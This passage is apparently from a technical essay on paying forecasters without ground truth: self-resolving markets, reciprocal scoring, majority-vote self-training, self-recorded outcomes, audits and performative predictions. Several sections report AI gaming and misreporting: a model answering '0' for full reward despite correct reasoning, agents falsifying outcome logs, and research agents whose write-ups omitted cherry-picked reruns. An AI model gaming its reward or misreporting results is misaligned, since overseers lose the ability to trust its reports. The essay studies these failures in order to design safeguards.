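1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with what she knows privately, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α.
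3. When it ends, the last report becomes the reference, q.
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid for improving on the report just before hers.

If that earlier report was r₀ and hers is r, she receives

q ln(r/r₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀)).

A forecaster earns her gain in log reward over the previous forecaster, averaged as if the event had probability q, where q is the last report in the market. If she moves the market from 50% to 60% and the last report is 70%, she earns 0.061. If the last report is 40%, she loses 0.061.

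The payment is linear in q, so her best report is the average final forecast she expects. If she reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, that average equals her own belief, for the same reason that an honest forecaster's expected revision is zero. But she may do better by misleading them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster's private evidence will move her to either 49% or 99%. It moves her to 49%, and the next forecaster, who supplies the reference, knows almost nothing. An honest report earns a log score of about −0.693. If she reports 99% instead, the next forecaster believes her and also reports about 99%, so she earns −0.055.

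Hiding a forecaster's report from the reference forecaster creates a different problem, because the report that scores best may no longer match her belief. Suppose everyone starts at 50% and each person gets one separate clue that is right 80% of the time. A forecaster whose clue points to yes believes 80%, but her best report is 61%, the average report she expects from the reference forecaster. If the reference forecaster had three separate clues, the forecaster's best report would be 70%.

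Both problems shrink as the reference forecaster gains information that the first forecaster lacks, which is why the market scores people only against someone at least k places later. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a forecaster's belief and the reference she expects shrinks exponentially as k grows. With clues that are right 80% of the time, their bound is 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ, or about 10 percentage points for k = 10 and 1 point for k = 20. Honesty becomes strictly best at a smaller k, because a forecaster can lie only by reporting as if she had seen a different clue, and a lie that large is costly. By their formula, k = 6 is enough here. With α at 2%, the market would have 50 forecasters on average and score about 44 of them. The random ending keeps people from knowing that they are among the last six, whose reports cannot affect their pay.

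### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem states that, for large enough k, honest reporting by everyone is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that a forecaster who expects the others to be honest, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, loses on average by being dishonest herself. The theorem assumes that:

- forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, share the same starting beliefs, and know all this about one another;
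- each possible piece of private evidence leads to a different probability, so later forecasters can work out from a report what its author saw;
- once the outcome is fixed, one forecaster's evidence says nothing about another's;
- everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and no single piece is close to conclusive.

The independence assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. If twenty forecasters have read the same flawed study, the last report reflects the flaw, and the market pays forecasters for agreeing with that report. An ordinary prediction market would eventually penalize them, because it pays on the outcome.

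The market also has equilibria in which nobody is honest. If everyone expects everyone else to report 90%, each does best to report 90% too. This is unattractive because the market pays for improvement on the previous report, so everyone scored after the first forecaster earns zero. Everyone could also swap the meanings of yes and no, which pays as well as honesty, though forecasters are unlikely to coordinate on this by accident. The problem is worse if the market scores each person against whoever comes a fixed, even number of places later. Forecasters could then alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each one contradicts the previous report, agrees with her reference, and earns an infinite reward. Using a single final reference prevents this. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call for testing the market on both resolvable and unresolvable questions.

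### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler scheme in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divided forecasters into two groups and paid each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The risk is that forecasters will agree on an answer without doing any work. The paper illustrates this with three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from future pandemics. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, or do no work and all say zero. The no-work equilibrium disappears if everyone knows that one of them always does the work and expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

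Private knowledge is harder to reward when forecasts are scored against each other. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, and an expert paid for agreement may do better to say Florida. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%.

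In their first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, giving five percentiles for each. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the outcome, another based on how close they were to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale.

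| Group | Error of the 50th percentile | Error over all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the 50th percentile, the two scored groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Over all five percentiles, the group scored against the outcome did better (p = 0.03). However, the five-percentile measure adds up the squared distances from each percentile to the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule for percentiles. A forecaster would minimize it by giving the same number five times, so the difference may partly reflect narrower ranges instead of better forecasts.

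*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting people they knew to be more skilled, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting equals would have. The experiment therefore supports using a better-informed reference, as the self-resolving market does, more than having equals predict each other. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their forecasts converged, but the method rewards convergence, so this is weak evidence of accuracy.

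### One forecaster as both sides

These schemes depend on a reference forecaster with separate information and interests. Suppose a developer instead scores a model's first report against its second, using the log score, and uses the result to train both reports. A model that reports 30% twice scores 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.611. If it reports 100% twice, or 0% twice, it scores 0, the highest possible score, regardless of the evidence. Scoring the squared gap between the reports doesn't help, because the model gets a perfect score by repeating any number. Strict propriety makes matching the second report the best choice for the first, but it doesn't constrain the second.

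Temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, removes the direct incentive to change the second report. The training program treats the later forecast as a fixed number and adjusts the model only to bring its earlier forecast closer to that number. It trains the last forecast before resolution on the outcome. If the later forecasts are honest, they average to the right earlier forecast, and they are less noisy than outcomes. In the earlier example, a 40% forecast later becomes 70% or 20%. The later forecast has a variance of 0.06 and the outcome 0.24, so telling an honest 40% from a report of 30% takes 96 questions instead of 384.

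The disadvantage is that the earlier forecast also learns the later one's errors. If the later forecasts are 80% and 30% instead of 70% and 20%, the earlier one settles at 50%. Those errors can then grow, because the same parameters produce both forecasts and raising one tends to raise the other. Suppose the later forecast always comes out b higher than the earlier one without good reason, and the program uses the real outcome as the target for a share λ of questions and the later forecast for the rest. The earlier forecast r settles where

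r = λp + (1 − λ)(r + b),

which is (1 − λ)b/λ above the correct probability p. With a b of 2 percentage points, the final error is 2 points if half the targets are outcomes, 8 points if a fifth are, and 18 points if a tenth are. With no outcomes at all, the forecast keeps rising toward 100%. If b is zero, it stays wherever it started. *AlphaBet* avoids this problem by scoring every dated forecast against the final outcome, at the price of noisier rewards.

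### Training on a model's own majority answer

Developers also train models on their own answers when they have no answer key. In the usual method, the model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as the correct label and gives every matching answer a reward of 1. The label stays fixed during each update, as in temporal-difference learning, but the updated model produces the next label.

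Taking more samples makes the majority more stable but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The error from drawing too few samples shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but the error from a model whose most common answer is wrong does not shrink. If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 79% of the time.

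Even so, the method often works well at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, once with true labels and once with majority labels. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on a separate test set rose by 26 percentage points with true labels and 24 with majority labels. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels, but only to 77.2% with majority labels. The model trained on majority labels therefore mostly learned to give its majority answer more reliably, although it also corrected some wrong majorities, including 13 of the 66 hardest test problems that it had got wrong by majority vote.

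Wilson and colleagues explain that a wrong label has little effect on its own question, because each update combines many questions. Wrong labels do lasting harm only if they push the model in a common direction. Randomly reversing 30% of the true rewards left the average direction of the update unchanged. Reversing 20% of them by a rule based on answer length turned the update largely away from its original direction, and reversing 31% turned it slightly against that direction. This matters for forecasting because errors such as overconfidence or a habit of expecting change can affect many questions in the same way.

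Longer training can reinforce wrong majorities. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, the majority reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are more common on harder problems. In a run described in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting the same loophole as the forecaster who reports certainty twice. It answered "0" to unrelated science problems and received the full reward. On one of them, it did so even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams.

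Calibration can worsen well before such a collapse. If a user measures a model's confidence by the share of its answers that match, training on majority labels inflates that confidence. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the gap between average agreement and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority labels, but stayed at 9 to 10 with true labels. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a different model on competition problems, and agreement also rose faster with majority labels.

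Some developers reward the model's confidence directly, measured by how concentrated its probabilities are on particular words. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, warn that continued training on such a reward can raise confidence while accuracy falls. But *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that a confidence-based reward improved calibration without harming accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Such a reward can help if the model's more confident answers are more often right, but it is computed without checking whether they are.

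Freezing the labels prevents this feedback, but the model improves less. Wilson and colleagues found that majority labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that true labels would. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a compromise that takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and also requires agreement across related questions.

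### Market prices as labels

Prediction market prices give developers a reference for scoring forecasts that doesn't come from the model itself. Lee and colleagues recommend using market data much more aggressively to train forecasting models. If the developer replaces the outcome in the Brier reward with the market price, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the average price of questions with the same evidence. Prices vary much less than outcomes, and they are available while a question is still open.

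As with Mantic's reference forecast, more training data does not remove errors that similar questions share. Suppose a type of event happens 30% of the time but the market prices it at 35%. A model trained on prices will also forecast 35%. The average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, which falls below the market's 0.0025 after 84 questions. If the market were only two points too high, that would take 525 questions. Prices are therefore most useful for types of question with few resolved examples.

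Errors that vary randomly from one question to the next average out, so a model trained on prices can become more accurate than the individual prices it learned from. But a model trained to match the Metaculus forecasters that Hoga and Lehmann studied would copy their overly high forecasts on early-yes questions. A developer can measure and correct this bias, but only with questions whose outcomes are known.

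## Forecasters that record their own outcomes

Any method that learns from outcomes needs someone to record them. Suppose a coding agent forecasts whether its latest change will still work in a week. A week later it checks, logs the result, and learns from the score. Because the agent resolves its own forecast, training may teach it to log whichever result scores best. It may also log a wrong result by mistake. Mistakes unrelated to the forecast shift the forecast with the best expected score by a predictable amount, which a developer can correct for. But if the agent chooses its records to suit its forecasts, the score no longer depends on the event.

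### Honest recording errors

Suppose 5% of records are wrong, whether or not the event happened. A forecaster who believes an event has a 99% chance should then expect the log to show a yes with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. Her score depends only on the log, so under any strictly proper rule she does best to report 94.1%, which is her true probability for the record but lower than her probability for the event.

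In general, if the resolver misses a share e₁ of events and wrongly logs a share e₀ of non-events as events, the best report is

m = (1 − e₁)p + e₀(1 − p).

Unequal outcome weights distort reports for intermediate beliefs but not for beliefs of 0% or 100%, whereas recording errors distort reports most at those extremes. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the report with the best expected score is always between 5% and 95%, whatever the forecaster believes. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, a 2024 text, describes the same effect for forecasts of continuous quantities, where noisy observations favour more spread-out forecasts.

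An error rate of 5% is realistic. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes and resolves forecasting questions. An expert forecaster checked 100 of its 1,499 resolutions and found four wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9% with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 89.3% of Polymarket questions. People who submitted answers to UMA, a service that settles such questions, were right 98.2% of the time, and UMA's own bot was right 99.3% of the time on sports and asset prices. The table shows the best report at each error rate, assuming errors are equally likely in both directions.

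| Records wrong | Belief 1% | Belief 30% | Belief 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (UMA's bot, sports and prices) | 1.7% | 30.3% | 98.3% |
| 1.8% (people answering for UMA) | 2.8% | 30.7% | 97.2% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 32.0% | 94.1% |
| 10.7% (GPT-4o) | 11.5% | 34.3% | 88.5% |

The probability a forecaster should report depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number. In the automated system, 29% of questions resolved yes. If all its errors were missed events, it would miss about 14% of events, and a forecaster that considers an event 99% likely should report 85%. If all its errors were false alarms, a forecaster that considers an event 1% likely should report 7%.

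Errors are also more common on certain kinds of questions. The survey's examples include whether one announcement came before another, and how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally, where counting requires transcribing a video. A model that learns to recognise such questions will hedge more on them than on football scores.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can make honest reports optimal again by converting each report into a forecast of the log entry before scoring it. If the forecaster reports 99%, the program scores 94.1% against the log. A forecaster who believes 99% then does best by reporting 99%, because the program converts that report into the correct forecast of the log entry.

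*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) changes the score instead. If the log contains a yes, the forecaster receives

[(1 − e₀)S(r, 1) − e₁S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

and if it contains a no, she receives

[(1 − e₁)S(r, 0) − e₀S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

When the Brier reward is corrected for a 5% error rate in the log, a report of 99% earns +0.0543 for a logged yes and −1.0345 for a logged no. If the event happened, the log contains a yes 95% of the time, so the report earns an average of 0.95 × 0.0543 − 0.05 × 1.0345 = −0.0001, exactly what it would earn against a perfect record. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project that forecasts whether published studies will replicate, uses this property to score forecasts when nobody has yet repeated the study. Meteorologists have a similar correction for faulty weather observations, which *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*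 (2018) credits to Ferro.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that the correction fails if e₀ and e₁ add up to 1. A yes in the log is then equally likely whether or not the event happened, so the log contains no information about the event. Otherwise, the correction works but makes the score noisier. In the earlier example, telling an honest report of 70% from a report of 60% took 336 questions. With corrected scores, it takes 430 at a 5% error rate and 583 at GPT-4o's error rate.

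The developer also has to know the error rates fairly precisely. Suppose the automated system's true error rate is 4.9% in each direction. A forecaster with a belief of 99% does best to report 96% if the developer corrects for 1.6%, the low end of the interval, and 100% if the developer corrects for 9.8%. Checking more records narrows the interval, but careful checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, so 1,000 checks would take more than 200 hours. *Replication Markets* instead estimates the error rates from the pattern of many people's forecasts across many questions, which an agent that works alone doesn't have.

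### Records that lean toward the forecast

Both corrections assume that errors are independent of the report. A forecaster who resolves her own questions can violate this assumption without lying, because she already knows what she predicted when she interprets unclear outcomes.

Suppose 10% of outcomes are unclear, and an agent records each of these as a yes if it reported more than 50% and as a no otherwise. If it believes an event has a 70% chance, it will record a yes with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.73, so it does best to report 73%. If it believes the chance is 30%, it does best to report 27%. Reading unclear outcomes in its own favour therefore makes the agent's forecasts more extreme, whereas errors unrelated to its forecasts make them more cautious.

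The problem would not show in the log, since it records a yes for 73% of the events to which the agent gave 73%. The standard correction would make the problem worse. If the agent faces equal numbers of 30% and 70% questions, a developer who checks the log by hand will find a 3% error rate in each direction. Correcting for that rate moves the best report from 73% to 74%, further from the agent's belief.

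### False records and audits

An agent with full control of the outcome log can report 100% and record a yes every time. This earns the maximum reward, 0, under both the Brier and the logarithmic reward, regardless of what the agent believes or what happens. The same loophole exists when a developer scores a model's first report against its second.

Random audits could make false records unprofitable. The following model is an illustration, not a description of an existing system. It assumes that:

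- an auditor checks each record with the same probability a, whatever the agent reported or recorded, and always finds the true outcome;
- an agent that made a false record keeps the score it earned, but pays a penalty K if the auditor checks that record;
- the agent knows a and K, learns the true outcome before it writes the record, and maximises its average reward.

If an auditor checks a fraction a of the records and applies a penalty K to each false one, the expected penalty for a false record is aK. Under the Brier reward, an agent that reported r for an event that didn't happen can change its score from −r² to −(1 − r)² by recording that it did. The gain is 2r − 1, which is at most 1, the range of the score. A false record therefore can't raise the agent's expected score if aK is at least 1. If the auditor checks one record in ten, the penalty has to be at least 10.

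When the agent is less certain, a smaller penalty is enough to make honesty at least as good as dishonesty. If the agent reports 100% and always records a yes, it falsifies the record only when the event doesn't happen, so its expected reward is −(1 − p)aK. The expected reward for honesty is −p(1 − p), which is at least as high when aK is at least p. Below 50%, the better dishonest plan is to report 0% and always record a no, and the threshold becomes 1 − p. With a belief of 70% and an aK of 0.5, the dishonest plan is better, with an expected reward of −0.15 compared with −0.21 for honesty.

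For the log reward, the same comparison gives a threshold that grows without limit as the belief approaches certainty. The table shows this threshold, which is the smallest aK at which honesty scores at least as well as dishonesty.

| Belief | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 2.04 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.25 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 5.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 7.91 |

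Under the log reward, no finite penalty deters falsification for every belief, because a confident forecaster who turns out to be wrong can avoid an arbitrarily large loss by falsifying one record. Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the gain from a false record to 6.9, so an aK of 6.9 is enough. That is still about seven times the value required under the Brier reward.

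Real audits would be less effective than this model suggests. If the auditor is wrong 5% of the time, honest agents are sometimes penalized too, and under the Brier reward aK has to reach 1.11. Standard GRPO would also limit the effect of large penalties. If one of eight attempts incurs a penalty far larger than any difference in score, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.6, however large the penalty was. A developer who uses that division can't make up for rare audits with larger penalties.

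### How agents and people grade themselves

Research agents already write up their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training language models. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from a recent human method. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI allowed for the method's slower training and excluded out-of-scope gains.

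Both write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the researchers had to check every result themselves.

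Most of these claims misled by omission, which is harder to audit than a false entry. Suppose a useless method's measured score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. An auditor who repeats the calculation for that run will find no error, and can catch the problem only by knowing about the other nine runs.

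The futurist Ray Kurzweil's record shows how far a person's own grades can differ from other people's. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and gave his accuracy as 86%.

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong split the same book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them, each in a different random order. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group of volunteers put those two figures at 30% and 57%. In *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu found only 7% correct, but he graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, so his figure isn't directly comparable.

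Much of the gap comes from deciding afterwards what a prediction meant. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counted as true the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because music players and cameras are portable computers by his reading. He graded some predictions that had not come true as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. The number of predictions was also a matter of choice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* includes an earlier tally in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 of them as entirely or essentially correct.

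The outside graders could also be wrong. Kurzweil accuses his critics of picking out his failures, and a reader of Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might not know about the latest technology, or might interpret a vague statement in a way that made it false. But the two volunteer groups differed by 12 percentage points in the share of predictions they rated true, while Kurzweil's own figure was 44 points above the more favourable group's. A forecaster who relied on his own grades would learn to be far too confident. Excluding ratings without a verdict, about 48% of the first group's ratings were favourable. If that figure is right, someone who gave similar predictions an 86% chance would add about 0.14 to his average Brier penalty.

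### Separating the forecaster from the resolver

Developers of forecasting systems mostly avoid these problems by not letting the forecaster control the outcome log. They use three safeguards, each of which closes a different loophole.

An outside resolver that never sees the forecast still makes mistakes, but it can't lean toward that forecast, so its errors are closer to the kind that a developer can correct. Turtel and colleagues used a resolver of this kind. To test EvoForesight, Chen and colleagues ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both to find the outcome on the web and to score the prediction against it. This arrangement is less strict because Codex, though separate from the forecaster, may know the prediction when it interprets the outcome. If a separate resolver uses the same language model as the forecaster, both may also misread the same page in the same way, and the forecaster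 can then learn to predict the misreading.

**Criteria fixed in advance.** One of Turtel and colleagues' questions was whether the Trump administration would officially announce "a suspension or termination" of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. An agent that had given this a 90% chance and graded itself might count a cut to 25% as a yes, but the wording makes that harder to justify. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the source. When its program creates a question, it stores the website, the page address and the expected resolution time, which determine how the program will look up the answer.

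**Time-stamped forecasts.** An agent that can edit its forecast after the event can earn the maximum reward even if it records every outcome accurately, so auditing the outcomes would not reveal the edit. Han and colleagues prevent this by storing each forecast, with its time, before the outcome is known. Storing every forecast also prevents the agent from logging only its successes, which would skew the reward in the same way as selectively missing outcomes.

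### Agents that rewrite their notes

Recording errors can build up when an agent uses its scores to change itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, present an agent that keeps notes on its past forecasts and gives each note a weight. For a new question, it retrieves notes according to their relevance and weight, and turns them into a short guideline. It then forecasts twice, once with the guideline and once without. After the question resolves, the program updates the weight of each note it used:

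new weight = old weight + (Brier score without notes − Brier score with notes).

Notes that lower the Brier score gain weight. The outcomes come from Prophet Arena, a benchmark of real events, and are not recorded by the agent. Forecasts with and without a note are scored against the same outcome, so the note gains weight on average only if it brings forecasts closer to the true probability. However, it takes many uses to tell whether a single note helps. A note that correctly moves forecasts from 60% to 70% still has about a one-in-five chance of having a lower weight after 50 uses than at the start.

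With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent had an average Brier score of 0.14 on 500 questions over ten weeks, compared with 0.19 without notes and 0.17 with notes whose weights never changed. With three other models, the notes improved the score by only 3% to 4.5%.

An agent can learn the wrong lessons even from accurate outside records. It writes new notes about its worst forecasts, forecasts the same questions again, and keeps a note if the score improves enough. A note that just pushes the forecast toward what happened would pass this test. For example, if an event with a 30% chance happens, the note "expect upsets" looks like good advice.

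The paper's example also suggests a leak. The agent forecast a football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, giving Cincinnati a 35% chance of winning without notes and 55% with them. Cincinnati won, so the notes gained weight. But the agent's last search returned pages confirming that the game was over, and the agent mentioned a 33–31 victory in its reasoning. The notes probably got credit for an answer the agent had found online, despite a date filter on its searches.

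### Agents that forecast changes to their own code

An agent that modifies its own code can forecast what each change will do. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent in which one part solves tasks and another proposes changes to the code. A separate forecasting program estimates the probability that the modified agent will succeed at each task. If the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's past bias, is below the current version's score, the agent gets one chance to revise the change.

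The system stores the final forecast, then grades the result with a fixed benchmark instead of letting the agent grade it. For coding tasks, the benchmark checks whether the modified agent's solutions pass a set of tests. It runs even if the forecast is poor, so the forecast can't determine which outcomes are recorded. The agent can read the history of forecasts and results but can't edit it. The system also discards any changes the agent makes to the forecasting program while working on its task-solving code.

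Every five rounds, the agent may rewrite the forecasting program. The new version replaces the old one only if it has a lower prediction loss on the next five changes and forecasts the overall score at least as well. The loss is the Brier score when the forecasts are probabilities. This test is stricter than *Live-Evo*'s because the new version has to forecast results that nobody knew when the agent wrote it. In coding runs, new versions beat the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, a result at least that good would occur about 4% of the time. Agents that used the forecasts gained a median of 13.3 percentage points on new coding tasks, compared with 5.4 for agents without them.

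An agent like this could in principle raise its forecasting score by breaking its own code. If it makes a change that is certain to fail and forecasts a 0% chance of success, it earns a perfect Brier reward, just as a model does when it gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Xie and colleagues avoid this by using forecast accuracy only to select the forecasting program, and task performance to select the agents that write the changes.

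The forecasts still influence the results, because a pessimistic forecast prompts the agent to revise its code. If the revision works, the original forecast will look wrong even if it was right about the draft. Xie and colleagues therefore have the program forecast again after any revision and score only the final forecast.

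## Published forecasts that change the outcome

An accurate outcome log does not stop a forecaster from influencing the event. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, its readers may withdraw their savings and start one. A forecaster can therefore raise her score without falsifying records, by making the event easier to predict.

Let f(r) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published the report r. A fixed point is a report for which f(r) = r, so the reported probability is correct after publication. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because only these reports match what the forecaster believes after making them.

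### Why the honest forecast can pay less

Suppose f(r) = 0.2 + 0.5r. The event has a 20% chance if the forecaster reports zero, and each percentage point she adds to her report raises that chance by half a point. The fixed point is 40%. Her expected Brier loss (the Brier reward without its minus sign) is

f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r² = 0.2 + 0.1r.

The expected loss is 0.24 at the fixed point but only 0.20 at r = 0. Reporting 0% minimizes the expected loss, even though the event then has a 20% chance of happening. The table splits this loss into the penalty for misreporting, (r − f(r))², and the remaining uncertainty, f(r)(1 − f(r)).

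| Report | Chance after publication | Misreporting penalty | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A forecaster whose report affects the event can change how much uncertainty remains, as can a model that chooses its own answer. In this example, she gains by shifting her report toward 0%, because a lower report makes the event less likely and so more predictable. If a higher report instead makes the event less likely, she can gain by shifting toward 50%. With f(r) = 0.6 − 0.5r, the fixed point is again 40%, but the best report is 42.5%, which lowers the event's chance to about 39%.

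Some events have several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Honest reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that makes a run less likely. The forecaster minimizes expected loss, at 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. This raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, which is worse for the bank's customers than the result of either honest report.

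### How large the misreport can get

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. For a broad class of random, smooth responses to the forecast, the chance that the best-paid report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. They also limit the size of the error. For a yes-or-no event, a best-paid report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r),

where G is the curve of honest expected scores from the geometric argument, G′ is its slope and G″ its curvature. For the Brier reward, the right-hand side is f′(r) times the distance from 50%. If each extra point in the report moves the event by 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 points. For the log reward, the limit is about 4.5 points. In the running example, the best report under the log reward is about 18%, and the event then has a 29% chance.

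A score-keeper who knows an upper limit on f′ can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as she likes by using a rule whose slope, G′, grows exponentially. With G′(r) = e^(50r), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/50 everywhere, so an influence of 0.5 produces an error of at most one percentage point. In the example, the best report becomes 42% and the event's chance becomes 41%.

However, this rule gives an error near 75% about 72 billion times as much weight as one near 25%, so a model trained on it would learn almost nothing about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly tight guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially. This rule also gives its highest scores near the highest fixed point, which in the bank example means predicting a run, while its mirror image gives them near the lowest. The score-keeper would have to know which outcome she wants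 to choose between the two rules.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and the expected scores of honest forecasts form a bowl over it. Moving the report along one of the bowl's level lines leaves the honest score unchanged, but the event may respond in a way that shifts the true probabilities toward higher scores. To deter this, the bowl would have to bend sharply along the level line relative to its steepness, but a level line around a large area cannot bend sharply everywhere. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

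Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes, using the Brier reward. The report with the highest reward was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart. These responses are artificial, so the simulation shows that large errors are possible but not how common they are in practice.

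### Auditing the forecast

An auditor checking for false records only needs to know what happened. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an auditor who fines the forecaster for reporting something other than p, the event's probability before the forecast is published. The expected fine grows with the distance between the report and p.

In Chan's main model, publication moves the event's chance part of the way from p toward the report, as in the running example, where p = 40%. Chan proves that under a strictly proper rule, no fine is large enough to make p the best report unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. A small misreport adds almost nothing to the expected fine but still shifts the event's chance. If the expected fine for reporting r is k(r − 0.4)², the best report in the example is 0.4 − 0.05/k for any k of at least 0.125. That is 35% when k is 1 and 39%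 when k is 5.

Paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of a score solves this problem, because then only the fine depends on the report. But the auditor has to know p, which is what the client was paying to find out. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A training program could subtract the fine from the reward, so not knowing p is probably the greater obstacle.

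Reporting p is not always honest in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense either. In Chan's second model, an extreme forecast pushes the event's probability back toward 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay home on election day. If a candidate has an 80% chance before publication, publishing a forecast of 80% lowers that chance to about 69%. The auditor would approve the 80% forecast even though publishing it makes it wrong. The fixed point, the forecast that remains correct after publication, is about 73%.

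### Why the training method matters

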